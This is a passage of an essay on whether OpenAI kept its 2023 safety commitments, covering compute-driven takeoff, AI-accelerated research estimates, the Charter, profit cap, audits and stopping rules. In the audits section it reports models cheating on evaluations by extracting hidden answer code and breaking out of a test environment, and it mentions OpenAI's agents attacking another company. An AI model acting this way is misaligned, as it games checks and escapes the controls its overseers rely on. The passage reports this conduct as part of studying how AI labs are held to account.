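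Altman has given other reasons for the expansion. *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet* quotes him in 2024 calling large-scale AI infrastructure and a resilient supply chain "crucial to economic competitiveness", and in April 2026 he cited universal prosperity. Neither statement explains what happened to the worry about overhang, though both may be good reasons to build data centers.

One critic of the chip plan asked readers to imagine that all the technical and economic progress of the next century happened tonight. AGI would arrive tomorrow, and takeoff would last about a day. Speeding everything up therefore can't slow takeoff down. Something has to stay scarce for takeoff to be slow, and in Altman's 2023 argument that was compute.

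### Whether scarce compute is slowing takeoff

There is some theoretical support for the idea that compute sets the pace. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time. In the model this depends on A × C, where C is the computing power used for training and A measures how much better algorithms multiply its effect. Algorithms improve according to

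dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the computing power used for experiments. The positive number β makes further improvements harder as algorithms get better, and λ sets how much experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If companies halve the growth of both kinds of compute, the growth of A × C eventually halves as well.

The equation has no separate term for researchers, which becomes a problem once AI can do their work. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute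 did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

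Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have multiplied researchers' labor if overall progress has doubled in speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress combines training compute with better algorithms, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor, so AI must have multiplied labor by between four and nine. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra arrives at a very uncertain figure of about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

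On these figures, scarce compute greatly limits how much extra labor speeds up progress, since ten times the labor only doubles the pace. But it doesn't cap the pace, because in Cotra's model more labor always brings more progress, and better AI supplies more labor. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Compute may matter more than this suggests. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labor. (A METR staff note (2026) guessed the same figure in July for AI research as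 a whole.) If compute grows too, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then drops below half, and concludes that limits on research compute would be an effective form of regulation. On this account, the industry's chip purchases are helping speed up takeoff.

A further problem with Alexander's version of the compute argument is its prediction that years of intense research will use up the easy algorithmic gains. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. After almost four years of research at full speed, AI is helping people find more of these gains, but they could still run out before AI reaches Alexander's IQ 200.

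OpenAI's side can point out that the takeoff has been slow so far. The pace has roughly doubled over about a year, inside a company that outsiders could inspect at least in part, which doesn't look like an AI secretly making itself vastly smarter overnight. Nobody can test whether a later start would have made the takeoff faster.

Anthropic's case also bears on Alexander's third condition, since a company has to recognise the right moment before it can slow down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. AP (2026) reported the doubled pace in November amid calls for a slowdown, which Anthropic's chief executive had joined. If Anthropic is in the lead, it has not yet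 started using that lead to slow down.

Alexander still wants the extra time at the end. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause in the mid-2030s with AIs about as capable as the top human geniuses, and spend around ten years using them to solve alignment. This is the long interval after IQ 200 that he sought in his compute argument. He also accepts that delay can be dangerous, because chips and algorithms improve every year until almost anyone could train a dangerous AI on university-grade hardware. But under the plan, the two governments would gain time by tracking an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and raising the permitted level of capability together, so nobody would have to race ahead first.

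## Whether OpenAI's commitments could be trusted

The race and compute arguments both depend on OpenAI slowing down just when going faster would benefit it most. No law required this in 2023, so Alexander had to ask whether the company would keep its word. He gave a cynical answer and a hopeful one, and did not fully decide between them.

### The cynical reading

On the cynical reading, OpenAI is a normal corporation that wants to make money, and it publishes reassuring statements to defuse criticism. Alexander also passes on a harsher version from the writer Brian Chau, that a company warning that its products might take over the world is boasting that it is exciting and innovative, but sounds humbler than if it said so directly.

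OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding in 2015, long before it had a chatbot to sell. But Alexander recalled on Astral Codex Ten that people worried about alignment in the early 2010s wanted above all to avoid a race. They hoped DeepMind, the first big AI company, would go slowly and avoid hype. In his account, Elon Musk wrecked that plan by founding OpenAI, and the people who stayed after Musk left did all they could to start a race. Alexander wrote that OpenAI still hadn't given a good explanation for this.

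In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Altman has since added that a handful of companies should not control superintelligence. These are reasons for a second laboratory to exist, but they don't explain why OpenAI had to provoke a race.

Alexander was also suspicious because he had misjudged Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX. Before it collapsed in November 2022, people in his circle knew of the company's reputation for cutthroat behaviour but not of the fraud. He had liked many people there and thought most of them meant well. Afterwards he wrote down the rule he wished he had followed. If a man named Sam, who had said nice things about his blog, founded a multibillion-dollar company that claimed to be saving the world, he should consider that its leaders might be lying, or that they might be less clever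 than they thought and "their master plan will spiral out of control" before they got to the good part.

This is evidence that Alexander was a poor judge of such people, and so had reason to give little weight to personal kindness and good prose, but it isn't evidence that Altman was lying. Later events fit an honest plan going wrong better than they fit a lie. OpenAI failed to notice for about a week that its own agents had attacked another company, which looks much more like overconfidence than deceit.

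### Trigger-action plans

The hopeful reading of OpenAI's commitments allows for partly selfish motives. Alexander suggested, in what he called "total guesswork", that Microsoft had released a rough draft of GPT-4 as the Bing chatbot without the tuning OpenAI would have given it. He guessed that the bad publicity then gave alignment researchers an opening, and that OpenAI took up their ideas for both selfish and altruistic reasons. A promise made for mixed reasons is still useful if other people can hold the company to it.

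A promise has to be definite to be trusted. Alexander's example was the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, the company promises to stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander asked who decides what the chance is, what AGI means, and which projects are safety-conscious enough.

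Alexander proposed that OpenAI publish trigger-action plans stating in advance what would activate each commitment and what the company would then do, so that nobody could change the conditions once a promise became hard to keep. The equivalent for ExxonMobil would be a legally binding promise to change its ways at exactly 1.5 °C of warming. He set himself a reminder for 1 March 2024 to check whether the idea "ever went anywhere".

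Altman's post mentioned eight matters of this kind. He described only the first three in the table as things OpenAI had already done. He thought the rest were important or might become so.

| Subject | Altman's wording in 2023 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a rival | "a clause in our Charter about assisting other organizations" | Still in the Charter in September 2026, but not in Altman's newer principles |
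| Investors' returns | "a cap on the returns our shareholders can earn" | Gone since October 2025 |
| Nonprofit control | "a nonprofit that governs us" | Kept for safety decisions and the choice of directors |
| Audits before release | "important that efforts like ours submit to independent audits" | Outsiders test models on terms they negotiate with OpenAI |
| Review before training | "At some point, it may be important" | Outside assessors have begun to study training, in a pilot |
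| Growth of compute | "agree to limit the rate of growth" | No agreement, and OpenAI has sought as much compute as it can finance |
| When to stop | "public standards about when an AGI effort should stop a training run" | OpenAI has its own rules and is calling for shared ones |
| Government insight | "insight about training runs above a certain scale" | The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with very large amounts of compute, but Congress has passed no comparable law |

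### The stop-and-assist clause

OpenAI could have dropped the clause when it restructured, and its first plan, from December 2024, did not mention the Charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, made the company adopt the Charter before they would allow the restructuring. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got", according to *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy coalition critical of the restructuring. The coalition points out that the clause does not legally bind the new company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

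In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact. But Altman's "Our principles", published that April, does not include the clause or mention the Charter. In the closest passage, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. This covers more situations than the Charter's clause but requires much less, since nobody has to stop competing. In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five new principles guide its work. Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain how the new principles relate to the Charter's.

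The clause arguably already applies. Anthropic presents itself as safety-conscious, and it has the strongest public model. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of that year. If OpenAI is that close, a rival slightly ahead of it must have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

OpenAI could reply that the clause covers only a project that gets close "before we do", and that by Altman's forecast, OpenAI is about to build AGI itself. The Metaculus forecasters, who expect general AI in late 2030, could reply that nobody is close enough. The definition of AGI is also unsettled, since the Charter defines it as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", while Altman's 2023 post requires systems "generally smarter than humans". Until OpenAI answers Alexander's questions, it can defend almost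 any decision about the clause, including never using it.

### The profit cap and the nonprofit

In 2023, Altman gave a safety reason for capping investors' returns. Without a cap, he wrote, OpenAI might try "to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. In May 2025, he announced the cap's removal, explaining that it had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (OpenAI, 2025). He added that OpenAI would need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions, to make its services available to everyone.

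This is a fair argument about how much a company could gain, since no company is likely to capture unlimited value while it has strong competitors. But it doesn't address the temptation to take risks, which competition usually makes worse, as Altman's own worries about an unsafe race imply.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The same day, it added a note to "Planning for AGI and Beyond", which Longterm Wiki preserves, saying that the post "contains outdated information about our structure". The note links to OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the new arrangement but doesn't mention the former cap. At closing, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would keep access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI,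 which its earlier rights had excluded.

Critics thought the Foundation got too little. *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, published by Transformer, reports the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the Foundation with more than half the shares. OpenAI answers that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit itself a financial reason to prefer speed, the kind of incentive the cap was meant to weaken.

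The Foundation kept real powers. It appoints the company's directors, who must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk rules allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for delays twice and had caused others by requesting more information. These powers are narrower than those of 2023, when the nonprofit could, in Altman's words, "override any for-profit interests" and cancel obligations to shareholders if safety required it. But they are the clearest example of Alexander's hope coming true, because two public officials turned OpenAI's promise into an agreement they can enforce.

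It is less clear whether the Foundation can use its powers independently, because almost the same people sit on both boards. The agreement required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026. Paul Christiano became that director on 9 September and joined the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy assessment, calls this the "bare minimum" because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members had any staff of their own.

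Christiano is at least an unlikely choice for a company that wanted its board to keep quiet. He founded the alignment organisation that ran ARC Evals, and Altman thanked him in 2023 for reviewing a draft of the post. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk a lot if it "rises to the occasion", and he asked outsiders to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

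### Independent audits

Alexander guessed that Altman's line about audits referred to ARC Evals, a new project for testing AI models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals had already tested early versions of GPT-4, though not the final model, and found them ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without help. The project later became METR, which still tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that such assessments "protect against blind spots".

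METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its release, with access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR detected more cheating on its software tasks than in any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. About two weeks later, Sol and a stronger model began breaking out of another test environment to cheat.

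METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. But the larger weakness was that Altman, in his original promise, said developers should submit to audits but didn't say what a company should do after a worrying result.

The access improved later in the year. On 12 September Altman matched a pledge by Anthropic to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, named four organisations:

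- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, in what Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as six weeks of work on site.
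- Goodfire will study how the models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms are stricter than an employee's. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so, and they will at least know where the gaps are.

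NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that credible organisations were getting in at all but thought the pilot plainly fell short of the September pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting a different commitment, under a White House accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to full access, and OpenAI calls it a first phase.

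Outsiders can now see far more of how OpenAI trains and uses its models than they could in 2023. Altman's passage on audits has come closer to being fulfilled than anything else he wrote about institutions.

### Rules for stopping

In December 2023, before Alexander's reminder fell due, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which was quite like a trigger-action plan. The framework graded models by their abilities in dangerous fields such as cyberattack. Under the first version, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. An internal group advised the company's leaders, who made the decisions, and the board could overrule them.

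A revision in April 2025 allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. A company in a race has an obvious reason to want this exception, but it could let the least careful developer loosen the rules for everyone else.

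In August 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, the top level on its scale. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework called for OpenAI to stop further development at that level, and to have added suitable safeguards to the document before any model reached it. The company promised an update, but it restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra six days later. When the coalition wrote its report around that time, OpenAI had not revised the framework since April 2025, and the coalition described the safeguards for Astra as "being improvised at the moment of need".

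The trigger did lead to action, but the company decided how to respond afterwards, when it already had a finished model to sell, which is what a plan written beforehand is supposed to prevent.

OpenAI has had a second rulebook since May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and the EU's code of practice. The coalition calls it "watered-down". The older framework provides for outside testing, whereas under the new one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The new one also mostly leaves out models that the company uses only internally. But OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking the new framework, while the stronger promises in the older one still depend largely on the company's goodwill.

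In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should "slow or stop", much as Altman had in 2023. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

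They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first word of a passage, p₂ to the second, and so on for N words, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 8 means the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words (in practice, often pieces of words), so a lower score is better. Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Because it is a number, the standard is harder to change later. But language models surpassed people at predicting text years ago, so the score compares models with one another and doesn't show how far one exceeds human intelligence. It also doesn't measure abilities that a model gains from later training or from tools.

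The proposal doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman do say that the threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That threshold may be close, given the UK AI Security Institute's evidence that monitoring is getting harder.

OpenAI says in its defence that a company can't do this alone. It says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that without shared rules cautious companies will fall behind. That is a good argument for a common agreement, but it is also a retreat from the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing without asking others to do the same.

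### The dismissal of Altman and the superalignment pledge

Two episodes from later in 2023 tested OpenAI's reliability more directly than anything in Altman's post.

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, whom Altman had thanked in February for reviewing drafts of his post. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

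OpenAI gave a milder account in March 2024. It said an outside law firm had attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, and had found that his conduct did not require his removal. If so, the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. But the nonprofit's legal authority, which Altman had offered as a safeguard, had little effect once the staff and the main investor opposed it, and the Foundation's power to appoint directors could fail in the same way.

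The other episode concerned a promise of computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said that the team had struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that it had never received anything close to 20%. The company broke up the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

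This promise had been one of OpenAI's most concrete on safety, with a number and a deadline. But "secured to date" based the amount on the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, which would soon be a small part of a fast-growing total, and OpenAI gave no schedule that would have let anyone notice a shortfall in the first year. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the company has since dissolved three more safety teams, most recently the Preparedness team, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face.

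In February 2024, two weeks before his reminder was due, Alexander wrote about people who felt betrayed by Altman's chip plan. In July 2026 he discussed a proposal for a joint American and Chinese limit on AI, which relies much less on companies keeping their word because governments would enforce the limit.
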